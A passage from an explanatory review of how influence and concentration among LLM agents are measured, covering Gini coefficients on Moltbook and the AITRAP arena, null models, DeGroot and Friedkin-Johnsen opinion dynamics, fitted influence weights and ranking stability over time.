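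Finally, the studies collected different parts of the site. *Structural Divergence* covers 17,417 agents collected on 2 February, while Price and colleagues have only 15,083 from a period that ended six days later. They collected 192,410 comments in twelve days, but Zerhoudi and colleagues report 2.2 million on the busiest of those days. Price and colleagues collected at most 100 comments per post, and they acknowledge that their method may also miss content posted when the site was busy. Holtz's limit was 1,000 comments per post, which affected only a few posts.

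These gaps affect other network measures too. The share of reply ties that run in both directions is 19.7 per cent in Holtz's data, 3.3 per cent in Zerhoudi and colleagues' and about 1 per cent in Price and colleagues'. Price and colleagues' data leave out replies to comments, so an author who answers a comment under their own post creates no tie.

Comparisons with other kinds of inequality need similar care. Holtz notes that the activity Gini of 0.839 exceeds the income Gini of almost every country. But activity on a forum can easily be more unequal than income, because people need some income to live on and don't need to post. Zerhoudi and colleagues claim that Moltbook is more concentrated than the most unequal human platforms, but they don't give a human platform's Gini alongside the claim. A fair comparison would need the same variable, the same rule for silent accounts and a period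 of the same length.

### Comparing a network with chance

One way to interpret a concentration figure is to compare it with what it would be if agents behaved at random. This comparison uses a null model, a version of the data that keeps some features and randomizes the rest.

The simplest null model assigns the same number of messages at random to the same number of accounts. Holtz's 6,159 agents wrote 128,906 posts and comments, about 21 each. Random assignment would give a Gini of about 0.12, so chance explains very little of the Gini of 0.839. Price and colleagues have 20,040 posts for 15,083 accounts, or 1.3 each, and random assignment would give about 0.46. If their posting Gini of 0.601 covers all the accounts, chance could explain much of it.

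*Structural Divergence* uses a stricter null model. It repeatedly takes two edges, say from A to B and from C to D, and swaps their ends, so that A replies to D and C replies to B. After many swaps the network is scrambled, but every agent keeps its in-degree and out-degree. The paper then compares a feature of the real network with that feature's average across many scrambled networks.

Because the swaps preserve every in-degree, the Gini of in-degree is the same in every scrambled network as in the real one. This null model therefore can't be used to test whether attention is more unequal than chance would make it, but it can be used to test whether other features of the network follow from that inequality. The fraction of agents in the largest connected group is close to its value in the scrambled networks, so it does follow from the inequality. Clustering, the tendency of two agents with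 a common partner to be linked themselves, is much higher in the real network, so the inequality doesn't account for it.

In the same test, the researchers used an algorithm to divide the agents into communities whose members reply to one another more than to outsiders. The sizes of these communities had a lower Gini in the real network than in the scrambled ones, which looks surprising beside the other Moltbook figures. Moltbook's communities were therefore more equal in size than expected from the degrees alone, though they could still be quite unequal.

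These communities are clusters of agents and are distinct from submolts, across which posts are spread very unequally. In Holtz's data, the ten largest submolts contained 85.1 per cent of all posts, and one, "general", contained 67.8 per cent. Exame found 80 per cent of recent posts in "general".

The null model swaps edges without regard to time, so on a fast-moving site a scrambled network can include an agent replying to a post that appeared after the agent had left. Some of the difference between the real and scrambled networks may therefore reflect which agents were active at the same time. Such overlap would produce clusters even if agents chose posts at random from the feed.

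### Elected leaders

Faulkner and colleagues simulated elections in which four of the eight harvesters were candidates. Each candidate had a persona that set how much it valued its own harvest relative to everyone else's. The personas ranged from altruistic, through prosocial and individualistic, to competitive. The researchers ran each combination of settings ten times. Each run lasted up to six rounds, and each round included a discussion of up to 50 contributions.

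Prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes, and competitive candidates often won none, but the discussion was much less one-sided. In groups with one candidate of each kind, prosocial leaders scored 82.60 on mentions and nominations to speak and competitive leaders scored 63.40, but the difference was not statistically significant. No persona stood out on betweenness, which measures how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. In groups that leaned towards competitive candidates, individualistic leaders scored higher than prosocial ones on a PageRank-like measure, even though they lost the elections. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that influence was widely dispersed.

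The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. Prosocial leaders received 30 per cent more mentions and nominations than competitive ones, and ten runs per setting may be too few to show whether such a gap is real. The comparison also averages each persona's results over many runs, so if one agent dominated every discussion but its persona varied from run to run, the averages would still look even. Computing the Gini of mentions and nominations separately for each run would show whether that happened.

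The paper defines the Gini coefficient as a measure for resources or influence, but the values it discusses are for the harvest. It gives a "Gini Index" of 0.79 for groups with elected leaders and 0.97 for groups with a fixed prosocial leader, and treats the higher number as more equal. The 0.97 can't be an ordinary Gini coefficient, because the paper's own formula has a maximum of 0.875 for eight agents. If both figures are 1 minus the Gini, as the column heading "Equality" suggests, the coefficients are 0.21 and 0.03. Reading the published figures as ordinary Gini coefficients would therefore reverse the ranking of the two groups.

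### A live arena with 22 agents

AITRAP is a public arena that opened in October 2026, with 22 seats each occupied by one agent. The agents add reasoning steps, called nodes, to a shared graph and earn credit when others build on them. Lei and Lei (2026), in *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, examined ten snapshots taken between 16 and 25 October. They tested four predictions from discussions on the platform's message board, including that the Gini coefficient of the agents' scores exceeded 0.7. An agent's score is its accumulated credit after the platform's taxes, refunds and bonuses.

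On 22 October, the Gini coefficient on AITRAP was 0.58 for agents' scores and 0.745 for the number of nodes each agent had written. The two differ because agents that write more nodes don't necessarily earn higher scores. By 25 October, one agent had a score of 7,782 from only 8 nodes, while another had written 3,533 nodes and scored 178.

Lei and Lei calculated confidence intervals with a bootstrap, drawing 10,000 samples of 22 seats at random from the original 22, with repeats allowed. The middle 95 per cent of the resulting Ginis ran from 0.41 to 0.72 for scores and from 0.57 to 0.84 for nodes. Both intervals include 0.7, and Lei and Lei call the prediction inconclusive.

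That verdict depends on what the prediction was about. Lei and Lei say that the 22 seats are all the agents on the platform, so they are not a sample from a larger group. If the prediction concerned AITRAP on 22 October, it was wrong for scores, and the interval is irrelevant. If it concerned arenas of this kind in general, the interval is relevant but probably too narrow, because the agents were not independent. They all worked under one set of rules and earned credit by building on each other's work.

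The prediction was probably correct when people made it, on 18 and 19 October. On 19 October the top four seats held 97.2 per cent of the total score. If there were already 22 seats, those four were 18 per cent of the seats, so the Gini was at least 0.97 − 0.18 = 0.79. By 25 October the top four held 49.4 per cent. In between, the platform had changed its tax rates, its rewards and the way some agents chose their next action. Lei and Lei don't attribute the fall to any one of these changes, because they came within two days of each other.

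After the changes, the top ten's share stayed above 92 per cent in all three snapshots for which it was reported. An index of the top four alone would therefore suggest that the arena had become less concentrated, even though ten of the 22 agents still held nearly everything. Lei Zhenbing, the paper's first author, created the platform and made the rule changes, which is another reason to want an independent analysis.

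### A Gini of answers

Some papers on groups of agents report a Gini coefficient that doesn't measure how influence is spread among the agents. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) studied whether a chain of agents amplifies social bias. Each question describes three people who differ in age, gender and race, and asks which should have priority, for example for an organ transplant. The first agent gives each person a probability and explains its reasoning. Each later agent sees that reasoning and gives its own probabilities.

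The Gini here is calculated over the three probabilities. In the paper's illustration, one agent gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, for a Gini of 0.267, and the next gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for a Gini of 0.400. A higher Gini means the agent favours one person more strongly. An indifferent agent would have a Gini of 0, which Li, Gao and Wang treat as the unbiased answer.

The two values are uncorrected. The formula in the main part of the paper includes the *n*/(*n* − 1) correction, which would give 0.4 and 0.6, so a reported Gini of 0.4 could belong to either answer, depending on which version of the formula was used. The paper's main results avoid this problem because they are ratios of the average Gini at each stage to the average for the first agent, and the correction cancels out. In a system that passed the answers through four rounds of agents, the ratio reached 2.04 when all the agents ran on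 GPT-4o-mini, 1.20 when they all ran on DeepSeek-R1, and 1.44 with a mixture of the two.

These results show that answers became more lopsided as they passed along the chain. They are less informative about influence between agents, because the Gini does not depend on which option ranks highest. If one agent gave 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the next gave 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the Gini would stay at 0.400 even though the second agent had reversed the first one's judgement. Measuring influence would require checking whether later agents favoured the same person as earlier ones. It is also unclear how much of the lopsidedness is bias the agents brought with them, since the prompt printed in the paper includes an instruction to consider age, race and gender.

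### Accounts, owners and models

All the Moltbook figures measure concentration among accounts. But one person can run many accounts, and many accounts can use the same LLM, so the concentration among people or models may be quite different.

If 100 accounts write one post each, their Gini is 0 and the effective number of accounts is 100. If one person owns 50 of those accounts and 50 other people own one each, the Gini among the 51 owners is 0.48 and the effective number of owners is 3.9. Merging accounts by owner can also lower the Gini. Three accounts with 1, 1 and 2 posts have a Gini of 0.17, but if the two smaller ones have the same owner, each owner has 2 posts and the Gini is 0. Merging never lowers the HHI, because the square of a sum is at least as large as the sum of the squares, so the HHI for accounts is a lower bound on the HHI for owners.

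Lei and Lei report concentration both by seat and by owner, which is unusual. Some seats had publicly disclosed that they belonged to one entity, and treating these as a single agent raised the Gini coefficient of scores from 0.577 to 0.625 and the share of the top four from 49.4 to 56.7 per cent. There is still some doubt about who counts as an owner. The paper states that Lei Zhenbing operates none of the 22 seats, but also that he created several test nodes through one called azone_agentglm_core, which appears to be the seat with the second-highest score.

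Evidence on who owns Moltbook's accounts is patchy. Prothom Alo's *এআই এজেন্টদের ‘মল্টবুক’ কী*, a Bengali explainer that credits the BBC, reports one researcher's estimate that about 500,000 of the 1.5 million claimed members traced back to a single address. If that address belonged to one owner, the effective number of owners among registered accounts could not exceed 9, because a third of the accounts alone contributes 1/9 to the HHI. But one address does not necessarily mean one owner, and most registered accounts never posted, so the estimate is weak evidence of who owned the active ones.

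More recently, on 1 October, Exame found that Moltbook listed 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 (7.3 per cent) were verified and linked to a human. An owner links an agent by confirming an email address and publishing a code on X. The number of different people behind the linked agents could be much smaller than 214,000, and the owners of the other 93 per cent are unknown.

The posts provide some indirect evidence of shared ownership. Holtz found that 34.1 per cent of messages in the first days were exact duplicates, and that seven templates accounted for 16.1 per cent of all messages. Price and colleagues found a tight cluster of 14 accounts that all promoted one cryptocurrency, with names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot. A single owner could explain patterns like these, but so could unrelated agents copying a popular message or enthusiasts with a shared cause. A researcher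 could treat each cluster of matching accounts as one owner, recompute the index and report both results, as Lei and Lei did for their disclosed seats.

Counting by LLM is harder still on an open platform. The data that Price and colleagues collected include each author's name, text and votes, but not the model behind the account. In a simulation, the researcher knows the model. The eight harvesters in each group of Faulkner and colleagues ran on one LLM, so the effective number of LLMs is always 1. Lei and Lei report that every seat in AITRAP runs a different LLM, but the names of the two top-scoring seats, traeglm and agentglm, suggest that both may use a model from Z.ai's GLM family. An index by model family would then combine these two seats.

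Moltbook also shapes what its agents do, although it is not a node in any of these networks. Agents that follow the standard routine all fetch the same checklist from its server. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to the site's instructions in 40 days, and found that content filters and posting limits altered behaviour immediately. After Moltbook redesigned the checklist on about 1 March, posts per day fell by half.

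## Estimating how far one agent moves another

Researchers check whether a message changed the agent that received it by looking for a shift in that agent's behaviour or by estimating an influence weight, which measures how much one agent's opinion depends on another's.

### Replies without persuasion

Moltbook's agents comment constantly, so the site is a natural place to test whether contact changes what they post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* reports two such tests. Both convert each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

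One test measures whether agents adapt their posts to the votes they receive. The researchers divided each agent's posts into consecutive windows of, for example, ten posts. In each window they took the 30 per cent of posts with the highest scores (upvotes minus downvotes) and the 30 per cent with the lowest, and averaged the embeddings of each group. They then measured whether the next window was closer to the well-received posts, and further from the badly received ones, than the current window was. As a baseline, they repeated the calculation with the scores shuffled among the posts in each window. The real and shuffled results were almost the same, and both centred on zero. The same happened when they compared short sequences of words instead of embeddings.

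This null result is weaker than it looks, because a few accounts receive nearly all of Moltbook's upvotes (the Gini coefficient in Price and colleagues' data is 0.992). When most posts in a window have the same score, the choice of the top three and bottom three is almost arbitrary, so shuffling changes little. The test therefore can't distinguish agents that ignore feedback from agents that hardly get any.

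The other test uses the posts that agents commented on. For each comment, the researchers compared the commenter's previous 20 posts and its next 20 with the post it had commented on. If the later posts were more similar to that post than the earlier ones, it may have influenced the commenter. As a baseline, the researchers repeated the calculation with a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on, to account for topics that were popular across the site. The change in similarity again centred on zero and largely overlapped with the baseline.

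The lack of votes isn't a problem here, but two other things could hide an effect. First, agents may comment on posts that resemble what they have just been writing about. Their writing would then tend to become less similar to the post as they moved on to other subjects, which could cancel out a small pull towards it. The random baseline does not correct for this, because the agent did not choose the random post. Second, the measure tracks what agents write about, so it could miss an agent that took a fact or a tool from another agent's post but kept writing on its usual subjects.

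Attention also doesn't necessarily bring influence over the site's emotional tone. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, which covers almost 2.9 million Moltbook posts, found that negative posts receive many more replies than neutral or positive ones. But the replies were mostly neutral, and there was little evidence that negative sentiment spread from one day to the next.

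In *The Spiral of Attention*, Covas ran 32 discussion sessions under four conditions. Some groups contained a Contrarian, which opposed the others with logical arguments, and some contained a Cynic, which was emotionally negative. Control groups had neither. Covas excluded first-round messages because they opened the topics, then counted how many of the remaining 1,152 messages replied to each agent. If attention had been equal, each agent would have received 25 per cent of the replies.

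The Contrarian drew 34.4 per cent of the replies and the Cynic 60.8 per cent. The Gini coefficient of replies was 0.118 with the Contrarian and 0.385 with the Cynic, compared with 0.026 in the control groups. In a group of four, the dissenter's share alone implies a Gini of at least 0.094 for the Contrarian and 0.358 for the Cynic, so nearly all of the inequality came from replies to the dissenter. Yet Covas reports that the other agents answered the dissent without adopting it.

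A count of replies would rank the Cynic as the most influential agent in the group, although it failed to change the others' views. It did change what they discussed, since they directed most of their replies to it instead of to one another. Whether the Cynic was influential therefore depends on whether the researcher measures the subject of the messages or the opinions in them.

### The DeGroot model

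Influence weights come from models of how people in a group revise their opinions. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the simplest in 1974. Each agent has an opinion expressed as a number, and in every round it replaces that number with a weighted average of the whole group's current opinions, including its own:

$$y_i(t+1)=\sum_j \ell_{ij}\,y_j(t)$$

The listening weight $\ell_{ij}$ is the share of agent *i*'s next opinion that comes from agent *j*. Each agent's listening weights add up to 1.

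Suppose three agents, A, B and C, estimate a cost. A gives weight 0.8 to its own opinion and 0.1 to each of the others. B gives 0.6 to A and 0.4 to itself, and C does the same. If A starts at 20, B at 60 and C at 100, their estimates change as follows.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| 1 | 32 | 36 | 52 |
| 2 | 34.4 | 33.6 | 40 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 34.1 | 36.6 |
| Long run | 35 | 35 | 35 |

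The average of the starting estimates was 60, but the group settles on 35, much closer to A. In the long run, each agent's starting opinion has a fixed share $\pi_j$ of the outcome, which satisfies

$$\pi_j=\sum_i \pi_i\,\ell_{ij}$$

with the shares adding up to 1. This is PageRank's circular definition without the random jumps, since an agent has more influence when influential agents listen to it. For A, the equation is $\pi_A = 0.8\pi_A + 0.6(1-\pi_A)$, which gives 0.75. B and C have 0.125 each, and 0.75 × 20 + 0.125 × 60 + 0.125 × 100 is indeed 35.

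If the three agents send equally many messages, the Gini of their activity is 0, but the Gini of their long-run influence is 0.42, out of a maximum of 0.67 for three agents. Part of A's influence comes from how little weight it gives the others. If A gave itself a weight of 0.4 and each of the others 0.3, its share of the influence would fall to 0.5 and the Gini to 0.17, even if B and C still gave A the same weight.

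The group reaches a consensus if a chain of listening connects every agent to every other and at least one agent gives some weight to itself. Agreement comes faster when the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of listening weights, a number between 0 and 1, is smaller. It is 0.4 here, so after the first few rounds, disagreement shrinks to about 0.4 of its previous size in each round.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

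DeGroot's agents keep no attachment to their starting opinions. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added one in 1990:

$$y_i(t+1)=\gamma_i\,y_i(0)+(1-\gamma_i)\sum_j \ell_{ij}\,y_j(t)$$

The number $\gamma_i$ is agent *i*'s stubbornness. At 0 the agent follows DeGroot's rule, and at 1 it never changes its mind. Stubborn agents can keep a group from agreeing, so the agents may have different final opinions, each a mixture of the starting ones. An agent's total influence is the average share of its starting opinion across those mixtures.

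To compute it, put the listening weights in a matrix *L* and the stubbornness values on the diagonal of a matrix Γ. Then

$$M=\big(I-(I-\Gamma)L\big)^{-1}\,\Gamma$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of *M* is the share of agent *j*'s starting opinion in agent *i*'s final one, and the average of column *j* is agent *j*'s total influence. The inverse adds up every route by which an opinion can travel, including the direct effect of an agent's own stubbornness, the effect through one listener, and the effects through longer chains.

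The results can change greatly with stubbornness, even when the listening weights stay the same.

| Stubbornness in the example | A | B | C | Gini of total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DeGroot) | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 for every agent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 for B, none for A and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

In the last row, B is only slightly stubborn, but it has all of the influence because nothing holds A or C to their starting opinions. In every round B moves a little back towards its starting opinion, and the others slowly follow. After five rounds A's starting opinion still makes up 72 per cent of the group's average, and that share takes more than 100 further rounds to halve. For a discussion that stops after five rounds, the formula would give the wrong agent as the most influential.

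### Fitting the weights to discussions between LLMs

Nobody sets the listening weights in an ordinary discussion between LLM agents, so a researcher has to infer them from how opinions change. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents answer multiple-choice questions over five rounds, with each agent seeing all the others' messages. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), CommonsenseQA and BBQ, a test of social bias. All five agents ran on the same LLM, either GPT-5.4 Mini or one of two Qwen models, but in some runs their prompts gave them different roles, such as doctor, mathematician or careless student.

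In this study, an agent's opinion is a set of probabilities, one for each possible answer. The researchers searched for the weights and stubbornness values that best reproduced how these probabilities changed. The mean squared error was 0.002, so each probability was typically off by about four percentage points. They then calculated total influence with the formula above, separating the weight an agent gives itself from the weights it gives to others.

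The fitted values varied widely from question to question. Bause and colleagues therefore describe the group as a "mixture of experts", in which a different member can decide each question. They also found that a few agents usually dominated the outcome, and that the more stubborn agents were the most influential.

The link with stubbornness partly follows from how influence is calculated. The groups nearly always reached a consensus, which Bause and colleagues note is unexpected under the Friedkin-Johnsen model unless, for example, stubbornness is close to zero. If it is, an agent's total influence is approximately its DeGroot influence multiplied by its stubbornness, rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. An agent with a stubbornness of 0.02 would then have twice the influence of an otherwise identical agent at 0.01. Five rounds of discussion are probably too few to estimate such small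 values precisely.

For five agents, the model also has 25 free parameters to estimate per question, made up of five stubbornness values, five self-weights and fifteen independent weights on others. Once the agents agree, further rounds provide almost no information about who listens to whom, since any weights reproduce a group that already agrees. The weights can therefore be quite uncertain even when the model fits the opinions closely. Bause and colleagues excluded the 4 per cent of successful fits in which the calculation of influence was numerically unstable.

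### Which agents gain influence

Bause and colleagues tested which characteristics of an agent predict its total influence. They measured confidence by how concentrated an agent's initial probabilities were, from 0 if it spread them evenly to 1 if it put everything on one answer. They defined competence as the probability an agent assigned to the correct answer, which the agents themselves could not know.

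Confidence was the strongest predictor of influence, especially confidence relative to the next most confident agent. In one example, the most confident agent convinced a majority that had started with other answers. Competence also predicted influence, but less clearly. An agent's role mattered too, and Bause and colleagues suggest that some roles make an agent sound more confident. The researchers also trained a statistical model on all of these characteristics to judge whether each agent was the most influential in its group. The model was right about 90 per cent of the time, but always answering "no" would have been right 80 per cent of the time, because only one agent in five is the most influential.

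Confident agents were also less likely to change their answers, which helps to explain their influence. Agents that started on the majority's side changed their answers less often too. Neither this study nor the one by Minegishi and colleagues tests the effect of an agent's position in the network, because in both of them any agent can hear any other.

Concentrated influence can improve accuracy if it goes to the agent that knows the answer. Bause and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which each question has one competent agent and the rest are evenly undecided between the answers. With five agents, four possible answers and a competent agent that puts 0.85 on the right one, their formula implies that following a single agent beats averaging everyone if the group picks the competent agent more than 31 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for picking at random. The threshold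 would be higher if the other agents were confidently wrong, and in practice the group follows confident agents, which may not be the competent ones.

Minegishi and colleagues removed competence as a factor by using a game with no right answer, in which 24 agents had to choose among three meaningless five-letter labels. In each step, one agent picked at random said a label and another added it to its memory, which held the last 20 labels it had heard. Eight agents ran on each of three models from the same family, one large, one medium and one small. Each agent's memory started full of its own model's label, and across trials the researchers rotated which model began with which label.

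The large model's label won most often in all seven families tested. In 108 trials with Google's Gemma 4 models, the largest won 78 per cent and the smallest between 7 and 9 per cent. The speaker is chosen at random, so the three models speak equally often on average. If a model's influence is its share of wins, the Gini across them is about 0.47. In a control with three models of similar size from different families, the win rates were 39, 36 and 25 per cent, which the researchers consider too close to chance to show that any model dominated.

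To explain the result, Minegishi and colleagues fitted an "assertion strength" *w* for each model by replaying every agent's memory and recording which label it said next. With two labels, if a fraction *m* of the memory is one label, the agent says that label with probability

$$x=m+w\,m(1-m)(2m-1)$$

With *w* = 0, an agent whose memory is 60 per cent one label says that label 60 per cent of the time. This rises to 72 per cent at the smallest Gemma model's *w* of 2.52 and 77 per cent at the largest model's 3.44. The larger models amplify the most common label in their memory more strongly, so they repeat their own label for longer while the smaller models drift towards that label.

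The assertion strengths came from the same runs whose winners they are meant to explain, so the agreement shows that they fit those results, but not that they would predict new ones. Among the models available only through an API, the fit also failed to separate large from medium, and the researchers did not use it there. The win rates don't depend on the fit, though, and are good evidence that size can give a model influence when no answer is better than another.

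### Coupling gain

Another approach is to measure an agent's response directly. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, gives an agent an opinion between 0 and 100, shows it a neighbour's opinion and asks for an updated one. This is repeated with different neighbour opinions, and the coupling gain is the slope of the agent's updated opinion plotted against the neighbour's. A gain of 0 means the agent ignores the neighbour, and a gain of 1 means it adopts the neighbour's opinion completely.

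| Model | Coupling gain |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 |

The coupling gains hardly changed when Yang reworded the prompt, or when the number came from no one in particular instead of from a neighbour. DeepSeek's gain was 0.47 when the number came from a neighbour and 0.50 when it was impersonal. The gain therefore measures how much the receiving model adjusts to evidence of any kind. A Gini coefficient taken over coupling gains would show how unequally agents respond, but not which agents they respond to.

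The gain measured between two agents also changed when the neighbour gave a written argument instead of a number, and it did not carry over to a group. With written arguments, GPT-5.5's gain rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27. Yang then measured how far each model moved towards a group of neighbours that gave written arguments, and ran discussions among six agents of the same model. Claude and GPT-5.5, the two models with the lowest gains, moved towards the group and reached near-agreement. DeepSeek, which had the highest gain, barely moved, and its agents stayed far apart. Across 16 models, the further a model moved towards the group in written discussion, the less disagreement tended to remain (a correlation of −0.70).

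The DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models both add up the pulls of separate neighbours, so an agent that responds to one neighbour should also respond to several who say the same thing. Yang found that the gain from a single neighbour and the pull of a written group were negatively related across 15 models, though the evidence is only suggestive (*p* = 0.07). If the pattern holds up, no fixed set of listening weights can describe such agents. Results can also depend on the number of agents. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint et al. (2026) found that interaction reversed individual preferences, an effect that did not grow in proportion to group size.

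### When the forecast misses

Forecasting a discussion before it happens is a more demanding test of the models. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, by Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL, reports such a test on networks of 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent started for, against or neutral on a topic such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work, and exchanged written statements with its neighbours for 80 rounds. The prompts told self-confident agents to give 80 per cent of the weight to their own opinion and open-minded agents to give 60 per cent, with the rest divided equally among their neighbours. A separate LLM scored every statement, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

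The agents usually came close to agreement, as the DeGroot model predicts, but they settled near a different opinion from the one it forecast. The forecast had a root mean squared error of 0.32. When opinions were grouped into for, against and neutral, it was right 32 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

The outcome depended more on the topic than on which agents started with which opinion. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could end up against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay there. Discussions of veganism drifted in favour of it. Yazici and colleagues suggest that the LLM acquired these biases in training. However, the speed of agreement closely matched the DeGroot prediction based on the second-largest eigenvalue, so the network seems to have governed how quickly the agents agreed, even though the LLM largely governed what they agreed on.

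The error in the EPFL forecast does not contradict the good fit that Bause and colleagues report, because they chose their weights after seeing how opinions had changed, whereas the forecast used weights set in advance. Some of the error could also come from agents that did not follow the weights in their prompts.

Yang provides a way to separate the two sources of a consensus. Run the same group from many different starting opinions and plot the average final opinion against the average starting one. A slope of 1 means that the agents averaged their opinions, and a slope of 0 means that they reached the same conclusion wherever they started. In between, the final average is

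$$m^{*}=(1-\kappa)\,m_0+\kappa\,p$$

where $m_0$ is the starting average, *p* is the opinion that the model favours by itself and κ is the weight on that opinion. For the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude's slope was −0.07, so κ was about 1. On debatable claims such as the merits of remote work, all four models that Yang tested had slopes close to 1. The EPFL groups showed a strong bias on topics that were also debatable, possibly because they used an older model and exchanged text for many more rounds.

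### What this means for a Gini of fitted weights

A Gini computed from influence weights is closer to the right quantity than one computed from replies, but fitted weights can attribute the LLM's own bias to particular agents. Suppose that 4 of 20 agents start in favour of veganism (1), the other 16 start against it (0), and the group ends at 0.9 because the LLM favours veganism. In the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models, final opinions can only be mixtures of starting opinions, so a fit has to give the four agents 90 per cent of the total influence. The Gini would then be at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, even if none of the four had persuaded anyone.

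A Gini can also hide the LLM's bias. If the LLM's favoured opinion has weight κ, the agents' shares add up to only 1 − κ. The Gini is scale-invariant, so it is the same whether equally influential agents determine the whole outcome or a hundredth of it. A reader also needs κ to know how much influence the agents had in total.

Agents with identical opinions cause a different problem. Suppose two of three agents start with the same opinion and have a combined influence of 0.8. The final opinion would be the same whether each had 0.4 or one had all 0.8, but the Gini would be 0.13 in the first case and 0.53 in the second. Unless their opinions diverge later in the discussion, the data can't distinguish the two cases, and the published Gini would depend on how the fitting program happened to divide the 0.8.

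When influence moves from question to question, the Gini depends on whether the researcher averages the agents' weights before calculating it. If each of five agents completely decides a fifth of the questions, the Gini is 0.8 for every question, but 0 if the weights are averaged over all questions first. The Gini of average weights is 0 because no agent is in charge overall, but it does not reflect that a single agent's error could decide an answer. The groups in Bause and colleagues' study had a few dominant agents whose influence changed with the question, so a Gini of average weights alone would understate how concentrated each decision was.

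Researchers can check for the LLM's bias by rerunning the same group with the starting opinions reassigned, much as Minegishi and colleagues did with their labels. If the largest weight stays with the same agent, that agent probably has real influence. If it moves to whichever agent now holds the opinion the LLM favours, the Gini coefficient reflects the LLM's bias rather than a difference between the agents.

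## Concentration over time

Suppose four agents hold a discussion, and in each round one agent, not necessarily the same one, receives all the attention. The Gini coefficient of every round is 0.75, the maximum for four agents. This is a snapshot measurement because it uses one window of time. A cumulative measurement adds up the attention each agent has received since the start, so its value depends on whether the same agent receives the attention in every round.

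| Rounds so far | Gini of the latest round | Cumulative Gini, same leader | Cumulative Gini, leader rotates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Unlike the snapshots, the cumulative Gini can distinguish a permanent leader from leaders who take turns, but it reacts slowly. If A leads for 100 rounds and B then takes over completely, the cumulative Gini is still 0.745 one round later and falls to 0.5 after 100 rounds under B. A reader could mistake this fall for a move towards equality, although every round was as unequal as before.

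Dividing the cumulative Gini by the average snapshot Gini gives the fraction of inequality that persists. It is 1 for the permanent leader, 0 for the full rota, and 0.67 if only A and B take turns. The economist Anthony Shorrocks proposed this ratio for incomes in 1978. If some windows contain more attention than others, the average must weight each snapshot by its share of total attention. Window length also matters, since treating all four rounds as one snapshot would make the full rota look perfectly equal.

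Cumulative measurement suits links that last, such as follows, because a follow from May still brings posts to the follower in December. An old comment is much weaker evidence of which agents the commenter reads now, so snapshots are usually better for replies. For Chirper.ai, Fadaei and colleagues built 52 weekly networks, each containing every follow created up to that week, and the last had about 800,000 links. Until the middle of the year, follower counts came close to a power law, in which a few accounts have vastly more followers than the rest. By week 52, the distribution had a broad peak at middling counts and a sharp drop at the top.

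### Keeping track of who leads

Top-k overlap is the fraction of the *k* highest-ranked agents in one window that are also among the *k* highest-ranked in the next. With *k* = 1, it is 1 if the same agent always leads and 0 if the leader changes every window. If the rankings in the two windows were unrelated, the expected overlap would be *k*/*n*, which is negligible for the top ten of several thousand agents but 18 per cent for the top four of AITRAP's 22 seats.

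Rank correlation uses every agent instead of only the leaders. Spearman's version, the most common, is 1 if the order of the agents is the same in two windows, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if the order reverses. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of novelty in what AI agents write, ranks agents every week on three measures and finds a correlation of about 0.7 between consecutive weeks on each. It then scores each agent by its median weekly rank, so a high score requires a high rank in at least half of the agent's weeks. Median rank would also separate agents that regularly receive a lot of attention from those with one popular post.

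The correlation includes only agents ranked in both windows, which is a serious restriction on a platform that most agents soon leave. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7 per cent of the 53,809 Moltbook agents that met a minimum level of activity had stopped being active before the end of a 40-day collection period. A rank correlation between the first and last weeks would mostly describe the few agents that stayed active.

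A transition matrix can include agents that join or leave the network. Each row is a group in one window, each column is a group in the next, and each entry counts the agents that moved from the row's group to the column's group. Here is an invented example with 100 agents in each week.

| This week | In the top ten next week | Elsewhere next week | Gone next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten (10 agents) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
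| Others (90 agents) | 3 | 37 | 50 |
| Not yet arrived (53 agents) | 2 | 51 | – |

The top-ten overlap is 50 per cent, but of the five agents that dropped out, three left the site and only two fell in the ranking. Dividing each row by its total turns the counts into probabilities. An agent in the top ten has a 50 per cent chance of being there the next week, compared with 3 per cent for an agent outside it. If these probabilities did not change, an agent would stay in the top ten for two weeks on average.

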